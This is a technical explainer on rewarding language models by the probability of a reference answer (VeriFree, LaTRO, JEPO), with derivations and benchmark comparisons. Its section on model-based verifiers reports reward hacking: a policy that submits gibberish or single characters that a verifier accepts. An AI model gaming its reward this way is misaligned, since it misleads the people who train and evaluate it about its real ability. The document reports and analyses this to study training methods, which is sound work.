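# Likelihood of a reference answer as a reward for training language models to reason

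## Reinforcement learning on reasoning, and why checking answers is a problem

One way to train a language model to reason without checking its answers is to reward it by the likelihood of a reference answer. The model first writes out its reasoning about a question. The training program then places a known correct answer after that reasoning, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Several research groups published versions of this method in 2025, mostly to replace a popular kind of training in which a program or a second model marks each answer right or wrong. Judging the replacement requires knowing how a language model assigns probabilities to text and how the ordinary training uses its marks.

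### Tokens and the probability of a text

Language models operate on tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to text y after question x.

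The same computation can score a text that the model did not write. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Suppose the answer "8/5" consists of the three tokens "8", "/" and "5". If the model, given the question, assigns a probability of 0.6 to "8", 0.9 to "/" after "8", and 0.8 to "5" after "8/", the whole answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432.

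A language model can score a text much faster than it can write one. Writing takes one run of the network per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Scoring a finished text takes a single run, called a forward pass, which gives the next-token distribution at every position at once. The program then looks up the probability of each token in the text.

The product of many probabilities quickly becomes tiny, so practitioners usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For "8/5" the sum is −0.51 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −0.84. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, here exp(0.84 / 3), or about 1.32. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1.

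The most direct way to train on such scores is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes questions with a reference answer, denoted y*, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the answer's tokens. In the pipeline described in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), SFT is the first stage after pre-training, and the answers are typically human-written. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts SFT with reinforcement learning because SFT makes per-token updates towards one particular text and never shows the model which responses to avoid.

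SFT on only questions and final answers teaches a model to state the answer straight away, without any working. For the model to learn the working too, somebody has to write it out. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that such demonstrations are hard to collect at scale, and that a model that copies human working can't surpass it.

### Training with checked answers

Reinforcement learning gets around this by letting the model write its own reasoning and scoring only the final answer. Given a question x, the policy writes a reasoning trace z and then a final answer y. A verifier, which can be a rule, a program or a second model, compares y with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The policy answers each question several times, and the update makes the rewarded responses more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning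 with verifiable rewards, a term that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 model.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from a base model without SFT. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses sampled for each. On mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a prescribed place, such as a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the correct answer. On programming problems, the verifier compiled the code and ran it against tests. A second, equally weighted reward was given for keeping the trace inside the right tags, but no reward depended on the trace's content. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

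The update itself follows the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(z, y | x) ]

Here J is the average reward, R is the reward of one response, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and E is an average over responses sampled from the policy. For each response, the trainer computes the change in parameters that would make that response more likely and applies it in proportion to the reward. The formula contains no derivative of R with respect to the response, so ordinary code can serve as the verifier.

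This estimate is noisy with only a handful of samples per question, so trainers subtract a baseline from each reward to reduce the noise. This does not change the average gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which is positive for a response that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse. A convenient choice is the leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), which is the average reward of the other responses to the same question. Ahmadian and colleagues credit it to Kool and colleagues.

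Suppose the policy answers a question four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. For the correct response, the other three rewards average 0, so its advantage is 1. For each wrong response, the others average 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3. The policy therefore moves away from the wrong responses as well as towards the correct one, whereas without a baseline the wrong responses would contribute nothing. If all four responses were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Such unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups would be unanimous with eight responses per question.

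DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response's own, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick prove that the subtraction gives the leave-one-out advantage times a constant. In the example the constant is 3/4, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation of 1, 0, 0, 0 is about 0.43, so the division scales these advantages to about 1.73 and −0.58. If two of the four responses had been correct, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the advantages 1 and −1. A correct response therefore gets a larger advantage when it is the only one in the group than when it is one of two. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost never or almost always gets right, and the training no longer maximizes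 plain accuracy.

### What the checker can and cannot do

All of this assumes that a reward is available. A verifier has to compute that reward thousands of times per training run without human supervision, and no good verifier exists for most kinds of question.

Rule-based verifiers extract the final answer, standardize its notation and test whether it equals the reference by comparing strings, allowing a numerical tolerance or doing symbolic algebra. They are fast, and the answers they accept are nearly always right, but they can reject correct answers written differently from the reference. If the reference is 8/5, then 1.6 is also correct, as *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. So is "eight fifths", which a rule written for numerals will miss. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds cases that depend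 on context, such as 0.5π and 90° for the same angle, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes" for the same duration. Someone can write a rule for each of these, but no set of rules will cover every equivalent form. In that paper's tests, the rules missed more correct answers as the models became stronger.

Rejecting a correct answer can push the policy away from sound reasoning. Suppose two of the four responses are correct, one ending in "8/5" and the other in "eight fifths". With a perfect verifier, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the second response has an advantage of 2/3. With a rule that recognizes only numerals, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and its advantage is −1/3, so the update discourages the second response because of how its last line was phrased. The policy can also adapt to the rule itself. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker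 rejected answers in English.

Checking answers with rules is easier in mathematics, where answers are short and have a fairly standard notation. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible to write adequate rules for free-form answers in other subjects.

A second language model can instead read a model's answer and the reference answer and decide whether they mean the same thing. Such a model-based verifier handles paraphrase far better than rules do, but Yu and colleagues note that training one requires a large amount of annotated data. The verifier also has to be held in memory alongside the policy and run during training. Huang and colleagues reduced the extra computation by calling a small verifier only when the rules had rejected an answer, but training still took about a quarter longer. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% in that run, compared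 with 55.0% with rules alone.

A worse problem is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in a model-based verifier, so the reward goes up without the answers getting better. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model as a verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples, and then trained a policy against it. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct diverged from it and later fell steeply. The policy was submitting single characters such as "{", or long runs of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. A verifier that gave its verdict directly, without first writing an explanation, showed no such divergence in the same study. Still, accuracy on a test set is poor evidence of how reliable a verifier will be once a policy is optimized against it.

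DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had already seen them lead to reward hacking. As a result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, where rules cannot check the answers. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added reward models for general requests, one of them trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that another model had compared. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

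Longer work is even harder to mark. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But as Gupta and Joshi note, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Most proofs are in ordinary prose, and a competent reader has to check them line by line. An essay has no single result to compare with a reference answer. Trainers can give a judge model a rubric, a list of points that a good response should cover, but both the rubric and the judge can be wrong. But people have written many proofs, essays and worked explanations that could serve as reference answers if there were a way to use them as a reward.

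The alternative is to keep the trace and drop the generated answer. The training program puts the reference answer in its place and computes the probability that the policy assigns to it. This probability is the reward in VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues. If a trace correctly arrives at 8/5, then "8/5" should be a likely continuation, and if the trace went wrong somewhere, it should be an unlikely one. The score takes one forward pass through a model already in memory, with no rules to write and no second model to train, and the calculation doesn't require the reference answer to be short. The score does depend on how the answer is worded, since a policy that usually writes 1.6 may give "8/5" a low probability even after a faultless trace. Using a reference answer also separates this method from rewards based only on the model's own confidence, or on the agreement among its own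 answers, which can be just as high when the model is wrong.

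## Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward

VeriFree uses the simplest reward in this family of methods, the probability of the whole reference answer, without taking a logarithm or averaging over tokens. Zhou and colleagues released it as a preprint in May 2025 and presented an extended version at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Their main argument for this reward is that, if only one answer string counts as correct, it exactly equals the reward a verifier would give on average.

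### From a question to a reward

The policy receives each question with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box between `<answer>` and `</answer>`. The program stops the generation when the opening tag begins to appear, before the policy writes its answer. Everything up to that point is the trace z.

The program then appends the rest of the tag and the reference answer from the dataset, and runs the policy once over the whole sequence of question, trace and answer. The product of the answer tokens' probabilities in this forward pass is the probability reward:

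R(z) = π(y* | x, z)

At each training step, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 16 questions, so each update used 128 traces and 128 rewards. They sampled from the policy's unmodified distribution and capped each trace at 3,000 tokens.

The reward depends only on the trace and the reference answer, so the policy doesn't need to sample an answer, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a study from Meta. This saves little when answers are short, because an answer takes a handful of tokens and a trace takes hundreds. Zhou and colleagues report that they let the policy finish its response and then replaced its answer, which gives the same trace and generates only a few unused tokens. Not having to store and run a verifier model saves more. The scoring pass is also lighter than a training pass, because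 it only computes probabilities and doesn't store the intermediate values needed to compute gradients.

The method needs a reference answer for every question. Some programming tasks come with tests but no reference solution, and Zhou and colleagues concede that running the tests may be the only option for these.

### Joining the trace to the answer

Appending the reference answer requires care because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, picks one of these sequences, and the model trains only on the sequences the tokenizer picks. If appending the answer forces a token boundary where the tokenizer would not put one, the model's probabilities for the tokens after it can be badly wrong.

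*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using OLMo2-1B, a small open model whose tokenizer treats "world" and the space before it as a single token. After "Hello", the model gave this token a probability of about 0.03. When the prompt instead ended at "Hello wor", the model gave the remaining letters, "ld", a probability of about 0.0005. The second prompt makes the word easier to guess, but the probability was about sixty times lower because the model had never been trained on "world" split at that point.

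Brackets and tags are especially vulnerable because tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the end of a punctuation mark in program code falls inside a longer token. With the tokenizer of Qwen3, the model family used in the VeriFree experiments, this happened for 52% to 68% of punctuation marks, depending on the programming language. The researchers then asked models to repeat a text and supplied the beginning of the repetition. When this beginning ended in a closing parenthesis, Qwen3-4B failed to produce the colon that came next, because "):" is a single token. Across all their tests, a badly placed boundary typically made the correct continuation about a thousand times less probable.

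In VeriFree, splitting the response after the complete `<answer>` tag can cause a problem, because the tokenizer may merge the final ">" with whatever follows it, and the policy's own answer may begin differently from the reference answer. If the program converts the response to text, cuts it after the tag and converts the pieces back into tokens, it can produce a sequence that the policy never wrote. The policy gradient assumes that the sampled sequences come from the policy, and updates on other sequences are called off-policy. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes the same problem in the training of agents. A policy might write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the trainer might later read it as "HAV" and "ING". The developers blame such mismatches for unstable training.

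Zhou and colleagues solve this by ending the trace one character earlier, at `<answer`, so that the closing bracket belongs to the answer. Standard vocabularies have no token containing "r>", so there is always a token boundary between those two characters, whatever follows them. This agrees with Hayase and colleagues' general rule for byte-pair encoding, a common type of tokenizer, that two properly tokenized texts can be joined safely if the tokenizer would merge nothing across the join. A new marker token would also fix the boundary, but Zhou and colleagues decided against one because the base model would never have seen it in pre-training, which could harm its performance.

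Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B without the fix, dividing the text at the full tag and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Training became unstable, and the model learned less well than with the original join. They attribute this to off-policy data. A distorted reward may also have contributed, since a sound trace gets almost no reward if a misplaced boundary makes the answer after it look a thousand times less probable. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

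### Why the probability can replace the check

Take a single trace z and suppose that the policy goes on to write an answer y after it. A verifier that demands an exact match gives a reward of 1 if y is the same string as y*, and 0 otherwise. The average reward for this trace is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward:

E[ reward | x, z ] = Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y*} = π(y* | x, z)

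The symbol 1{y = y*} is 1 if the two strings are equal and 0 otherwise, so every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer, which equals that answer's probability.

If the policy would write the reference answer in 30% of its attempts after a given trace, the verifier's rewards for that trace average 0.3. VeriFree assigns the 0.3 directly. Averaged over traces, both rewards equal the policy's chance of producing y*, so the two methods maximize the same quantity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state the same identity.

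The two methods give the same reward on average, but individual rewards differ. In training with checked answers, each trace usually comes with one sampled answer, so the trace in this example would get a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which answer was sampled. VeriFree removes this randomness, and Zhou and colleagues prove that doing so can't increase the variance of the gradient estimate.

The identity holds for exact matching with one correct string. If other wordings are also correct, the probability of y* is lower than the average reward from a perfect verifier. If the policy has almost no chance of reaching the reference answer, every trace gets a reward near zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the policy then learns nothing from the question. Exact-match checking has the same weakness, since the policy would produce hardly any correct answers to reward.

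### The two terms of the gradient

In VeriFree, unlike in training with a verifier, the policy computes the reward itself. A change in the parameters therefore alters both which traces the policy writes and what reward each trace gets. To find the gradient, write the average reward as a sum over all possible traces:

J = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y* | x, z)

Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

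∇J = Σ_z [ π(y* | x, z) · ∇π(z | x) + π(z | x) · ∇π(y* | x, z) ]

The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. Applying this to both terms leaves π(z | x) · π(y* | x, z) as a common factor. Summing over traces with the weight π(z | x) amounts to averaging over sampled traces, and π(y* | x, z) is the reward, so

∇J = E[ R(z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + R(z) · ∇ log π(y* | x, z) ]

The first part, the trace term, is the ordinary policy gradient applied to the trace alone. The second part, the answer term, has the form of supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, except that the answer comes after a sampled trace and the reward scales the update. The policy thus learns both to write traces that lead to the reference answer and to state that answer after them.

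In the actual updates, Zhou and colleagues subtract the leave-one-out baseline from the reward in the trace term, so the weight becomes an advantage. They subtract no baseline in the answer term. The reference answer is fixed, not sampled from the policy, so a baseline there would change the average gradient.

Suppose a question asks for the average speed, in km/h, of a train that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. The reference answer is "60", and the policy writes four traces. The rewards in the table are invented, and the other columns follow from them.

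| Trace | Reward R | Average of the other three | Advantage | Upward push on "60", R(1 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 150 by 2.5 and gets 60 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Sets up the division but does not carry it out | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Divides by 2 and gets 75 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| Multiplies and gets 375 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

Through the trace term, the advantages make the first trace clearly more likely, the second slightly more likely, and both wrong traces less likely. With an exact-match verifier and one sampled answer, the second trace would have received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so chance could have determined whether the update made it more or less likely.

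The last column shows how strongly the answer term pushes up the logit of "60", assuming that "60" is a single token. A logit is the score the network computes for a token before converting the scores into probabilities. As the logit of "60" rises, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − R, and multiplying by the weight R gives a push of R(1 − R). The push is strongest after the unfinished trace, where the policy is equally likely to give the right answer or some other one. It is small after the first trace because the right answer is already likely, and small after the wrong traces because the weight is low. Without that weight, the four values would be 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the policy would learn most strongly to state "60" after working that leads to 75 or 375.

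VeriFree makes wrong reasoning traces less likely, but whenever one occurs, the answer term still slightly raises the probability of the correct answer given that trace.

### Results against a model-based verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Their questions came from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from the web that covers many subjects. They kept only questions whose reference answer had fewer than seven tokens and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove poor items, which left about 61,000. The two smaller models trained for about 4,000 steps, roughly one pass through these questions, and the 8B model trained for about 3,000.

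For comparison, they trained the same base models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Other researchers had made this verifier by fine-tuning a mathematics model on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. The comparison runs also had a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the answer format and one of up to 0.5 for an answer that was longer or shorter than the reference. So the two methods differed in more than the source of the main reward, and the length penalty could lower the reward for a correct answer that was worded differently from the reference.

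The main tests were MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions from 14 subject groups, and SuperGPQA, with about 26,000 graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. Accuracy is given as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Model size | Base model | With verifier | With VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
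| SuperGPQA | 1.7B | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 4B | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Both kinds of training improved the base models by much more than the difference between the two. At 1.7B they tied on MMLU-Pro, and VeriFree's largest lead in the table is 1.3 points. With 12,000 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 0.4 points, and the published tables don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs. The results are good evidence that VeriFree can match training with this verifier, but weaker evidence that it is better.

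The 8B model's lead on MMLU-Pro came largely from technical subjects. VeriFree scored 71.5 in computer science and 85.3 in mathematics, compared with 63.9 and 81.8 for the verifier. The two were level in biology and business, and VeriFree was slightly behind in engineering, health and psychology. These results fit a little poorly with the method's purpose, which is to go beyond subjects where rules can check the answers.

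VeriFree's 8B model also reached a given accuracy on MMLU-Pro in fewer training steps, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the steadier gradient. The 4B model's average response on MMLU-Pro grew from 825 tokens to 1,241, so VeriFree did not improve accuracy by making the model skip its reasoning.

Results on smaller tests are less consistent. On GPQA-Diamond, a small set of very hard science questions, VeriFree trailed the verifier in the main results by six points at 1.7B and two at 4B, and led by half a point at 8B. But in a second set of results in the ICLR version, with nominally the same settings, VeriFree led by almost eight points at 8B (48.5 to 40.9). Scores on this test vary too much between runs to settle a difference of one or two points. When Zhou and colleagues averaged four attempts per question, the 8B models scored 45.5 with VeriFree and 44.1 with the verifier.

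Results on the mathematics benchmarks also varied. The 8B VeriFree model beat the verifier-trained one on MATH-500, by 80.8 to 76.2, and on AIME 2024, by 25.2 to 17.8. On Minerva Math, however, it scored 30.5, below both the verifier-trained model's 39.0 and the base model's 38.2. At 1.7B, the VeriFree model scored lower than the verifier-trained one on four of the six mathematics tests.

Zhou and colleagues also compared VeriFree with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, which had gone through the Qwen team's own multi-stage training. On MMLU-Pro, their 8B model scored 67.2 and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 66.9, with VeriFree's responses about a fifth as long. That comparison limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and the ICLR version adds tests with a longer limit. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 36% to 38% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 59% to 62% with about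 32,000. VeriFree scored between 44% and 48% with either limit, so it beat the thinking mode only when the limit was too short for the thinking mode.

### How far the results reach

The ICLR version adds a model from another family, OctoThinker-3B, built from Llama 3. It scored 36.2 on MMLU-Pro when trained with VeriFree and 35.5 when trained with the verifier, again a small difference. The base model scored only 5.2, mainly because it did not follow instructions well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to respond properly, which a model can learn from either reward. All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments don't test whether the result holds for much larger ones.

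To test whether reasoning skills transfer between subjects, Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics-related questions from the training data and trained the 8B base model on the rest. The model improved on both the general benchmarks and the mathematics tests. Some of the remaining questions, in physics for example, may still have involved calculation. The experiment also had no verifier-trained model for comparison, so it shows that reasoning skills transferred under VeriFree, but not that they transferred better than they would have with a verifier.

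Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between the average probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and conclude that this probability is a good proxy for reasoning ability. But the data points are successive stages of one training run of the 8B model. Training raises the answer probability by design, and accuracy rose over the same period, so a high correlation is unsurprising. It is not direct evidence that the reward can separate good traces from bad ones for the same question, which it needs to do at every step.

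Zhou and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice tests because the answers are easy to mark, although the policy had trained on short free-form answers. Better scores are a sign that its reasoning had improved, but they don't measure how well it writes free-form answers, which are the hardest kind to check and the main reason for doing without a verifier.

The restriction to answers of fewer than seven tokens also helps a reward that multiplies token probabilities, because the product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, a 20-token answer 0.12, and a 200-token answer less than one in a billion. Yu and colleagues built their reward from the probabilities of individual tokens partly to avoid this limit on length. For the ICLR version, Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B model on a dataset that included longer answers,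 and it scored 63.2 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 63.5 after training on their own short answers. General-Reasoner-4B, a verifier-trained model from the researchers who compiled that dataset, scored 62.8. VeriFree can evidently handle some longer answers in its training data, though this experiment did not test it on full proofs or essays.

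## Using the log-probability instead

VeriFree's reward, averaged over all the traces a policy might write, is the policy's total probability of giving the reference answer. Other researchers had already trained models to raise the logarithm of that probability, because statistical models are usually fitted by maximizing the log-probability of the data, as in supervised fine-tuning. For a single question, the same policy is best under both objectives, since the logarithm rises with the probability. With many questions, the logarithm changes how much each question counts, and the approximation that makes it usable also changes how much each trace counts.

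### The trace as a hidden variable

A dataset of questions and answers doesn't record the reasoning that connects them. Statisticians call an unrecorded step like this a hidden, or latent, variable. To get the probability of the recorded answer, π(y* | x), they sum over every value the hidden variable could have taken. Here that means summing over every possible trace, which gives the same sum that VeriFree maximizes.

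Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), at Google, took this view of reasoning in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. They maximize log π(y* | x), averaged over the training questions. One of their arguments for the logarithm is about hard questions. Let p be the policy's chance of reaching the right answer. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so if the policy solves a question 1% of the time, training on p gives that question a hundredth of the influence it would have in training on log p. A policy trained on p may therefore never learn the questions it can't yet solve.

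*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) describes the same bias towards easier questions when training with right-or-wrong rewards, including in GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. With many responses per question, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so a question's weight relative to training on log p is about √(p / (1 − p)). This weight is about 0.1 for a question the policy solves 1% of the time and 1 for a question it solves half the time.

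Whether this bias is a fault depends on the goal. Raising p from 1% to 2% on one question improves average accuracy as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another, but the first change increases the log-probability by 0.69 and the second by 0.02. Using the logarithm therefore puts more emphasis on hard questions, but makes the training objective match average accuracy less closely.

Phan and Hoffman's own method, TRICE, still checks answers. The gradient of log π(y* | x) is an average over the traces that lead to the reference answer, which cannot be sampled directly, so TRICE stores one correct trace per question. Each time a question comes up, the model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. The update then makes the stored trace more likely. A refined version also makes incorrect new traces less likely.

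When TRICE was used to tune a learned prompt for Google's PaLM 2-M, the model reached 74.7% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. STaR, an older method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces, reached 53.5%. By the end of training, TRICE had a correct trace for 98.8% of the training questions and STaR for 80.2%, which fits the argument about hard questions. But STaR also trained for long stretches on a fixed set of traces, which the model memorized, so the logarithm may not explain the whole difference. A simpler scheme that sampled four traces per question and trained on the correct ones scored 77.9%, higher than TRICE.

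### A lower bound from Jensen's inequality

Without the check, the trainer has to use the probability of the answer after each trace. The objective is the logarithm of the average of this probability over traces. Averaging a few samples and then taking the logarithm underestimates it on average.

Jensen's inequality gives a way round this. The logarithm rises ever more slowly, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

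log π(y* | x) = log E_z[ π(y* | x, z) ] ≥ E_z[ log π(y* | x, z) ]

The right-hand side is an ordinary average over traces, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. Each trace's reward is now log π(y* | x, z), the log-probability reward. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability the researchers care about.

Suppose half of the policy's traces give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are −0.11 and −2.30, which average −1.20. The bound is therefore 0.51 below the true value.

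This gap measures how different the policy's traces are from the traces that succeed. The policy writes the two kinds equally often. But among the cases where the reference answer follows, nine in ten have a trace of the better kind. Statisticians call this second distribution the posterior, written p(z | x, y*). The gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. To compute it, draw traces from the policy and average the logarithm of each trace's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the posterior. In the example, that is ½ · log(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ · log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51. In general:

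log π(y* | x) − E_z[ log π(y* | x, z) ] = KL( π(z | x) ‖ p(z | x, y*) )

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here, they are identical when every trace the policy might generate gives the answer the same probability.

The bound is therefore low for a policy whose traces vary a lot in quality. For example, if one policy's traces give the answer a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.000001 the other half, and a second policy's traces always give it 0.05, the first policy is right about ten times as often. But the first policy's bound is −6.9 and the second's is −3.0, so maximizing the bound would favour the second policy, which is wrong 95% of the time.

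As with VeriFree, the gradient has a trace term and an answer term:

∇ E_z[ log π(y* | x, z) ] = E_z[ log π(y* | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z) ]

The log-probability replaces the probability in the trace term, and trainers can still subtract a leave-one-out baseline. The answer term has a weight of 1 for every trace, whereas VeriFree weights it by the reward. If there is no trace, only the answer term remains, and the method becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

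### LaTRO

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), at Salesforce, trained models with this gradient in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*. Their method, LaTRO, also penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The reward for a trace is

log π(y* | x, z) − β · log( π(z | x) / π₀(z | x) )

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over traces, the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy's traces and the starting model's. The policy itself writes the traces, although Zhou and colleagues describe LaTRO as drawing them from the fixed starting model.

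Chen and Feng's team sampled 16 traces per question, stopped each at 500 tokens and penalized any trace that hit the limit. They trained three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K's questions and final answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the dataset's written solutions, which LaTRO never used. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K's test questions when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

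| Model | Before training | SFT on written solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the average improvement over the starting models was only about one point. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the models already answered those questions well. For each method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which somewhat inflates all the trained scores. The experiments show that a log-probability reward can teach a model to reason better, but not how it compares with a verifier, because they had no run with checked answers.

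### How the logarithm changes the rewards

Suppose one trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.000001 and another gives it 0.001. Their probabilities differ by about 0.001, and their log-probabilities differ by 6.9. For two traces at 0.5 and 0.9, those differences are 0.4 and 0.59. The difference in reward is therefore about 400 times as large for the second pair if the reward is the probability, but almost twelve times as large for the first pair if the reward is the log-probability.

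The log-probability helps on hard questions, where every trace leaves the reference answer unlikely and the probability rewards are all close to zero. It still shows which traces make the answer more likely. How useful this is depends on why they do. A trace that gives the answer a probability of 0.001 may contain a correct first step, or it may just end in a way that makes the answer's notation more likely.

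The same sensitivity can distort the comparison between traces. For example, the last trace for the earlier question about a train that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours might state "375" so firmly that the model gives "60" almost no probability. The probabilities are again invented, and each advantage uses the leave-one-out baseline.

| Trace | Probability of "60" | Advantage with probability | Log-probability | Advantage with log-probability |
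|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 150 by 2.5 and gets 60 | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.11 | 5.50 |
| Sets up the division but does not carry it out | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.69 | 4.71 |
| Divides by 2 and gets 75 | 0.1 | −0.37 | −2.30 | 2.57 |
| Multiplies and firmly states 375 | 0.000001 | −0.50 | −13.82 | −12.78 |

With the log-probability reward, the trace that gets 75 has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely even though it is wrong. This happens because the last trace's reward is so low that it pulls the group's mean below the other three rewards. The finished and unfinished traces also get nearly the same advantage, although one is much better than the other. Dividing all four advantages by their standard deviation would shrink them without changing their signs.

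### JEPO and the multi-sample bound

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Meta, reduce this problem in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* by averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm. Their method is called JEPO, for Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization. With n traces per question, the objective is

L_n = E[ log( (1/n) · Σ_i π(y* | x, z_i) ) ]

With n = 1 this is the bound from Jensen's inequality. As n grows, the average inside the logarithm varies less around the true probability, so the bound gets closer to the true log-probability. In the example where half the traces give the answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the true log-probability is −0.69, and the bound is −1.20 with one trace, −0.95 with two and −0.80 with four.

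Adding a trace never loosens the bound. Leaving out each of three traces in turn gives three pairs, and the average over the three traces equals the average of the three pair averages. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the three-trace average is at least the average of the logarithms of the pair averages. Since each pair is a random sample of two traces, L₃ is at least L₂, and the same argument works for any n.

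All traces in a group now share one quantity, the logarithm of the group's average probability. To get a trace's advantage, Tang and colleagues subtract the same quantity computed without that trace:

A_i = log( average over all n traces ) − log( average over the other n − 1 traces )

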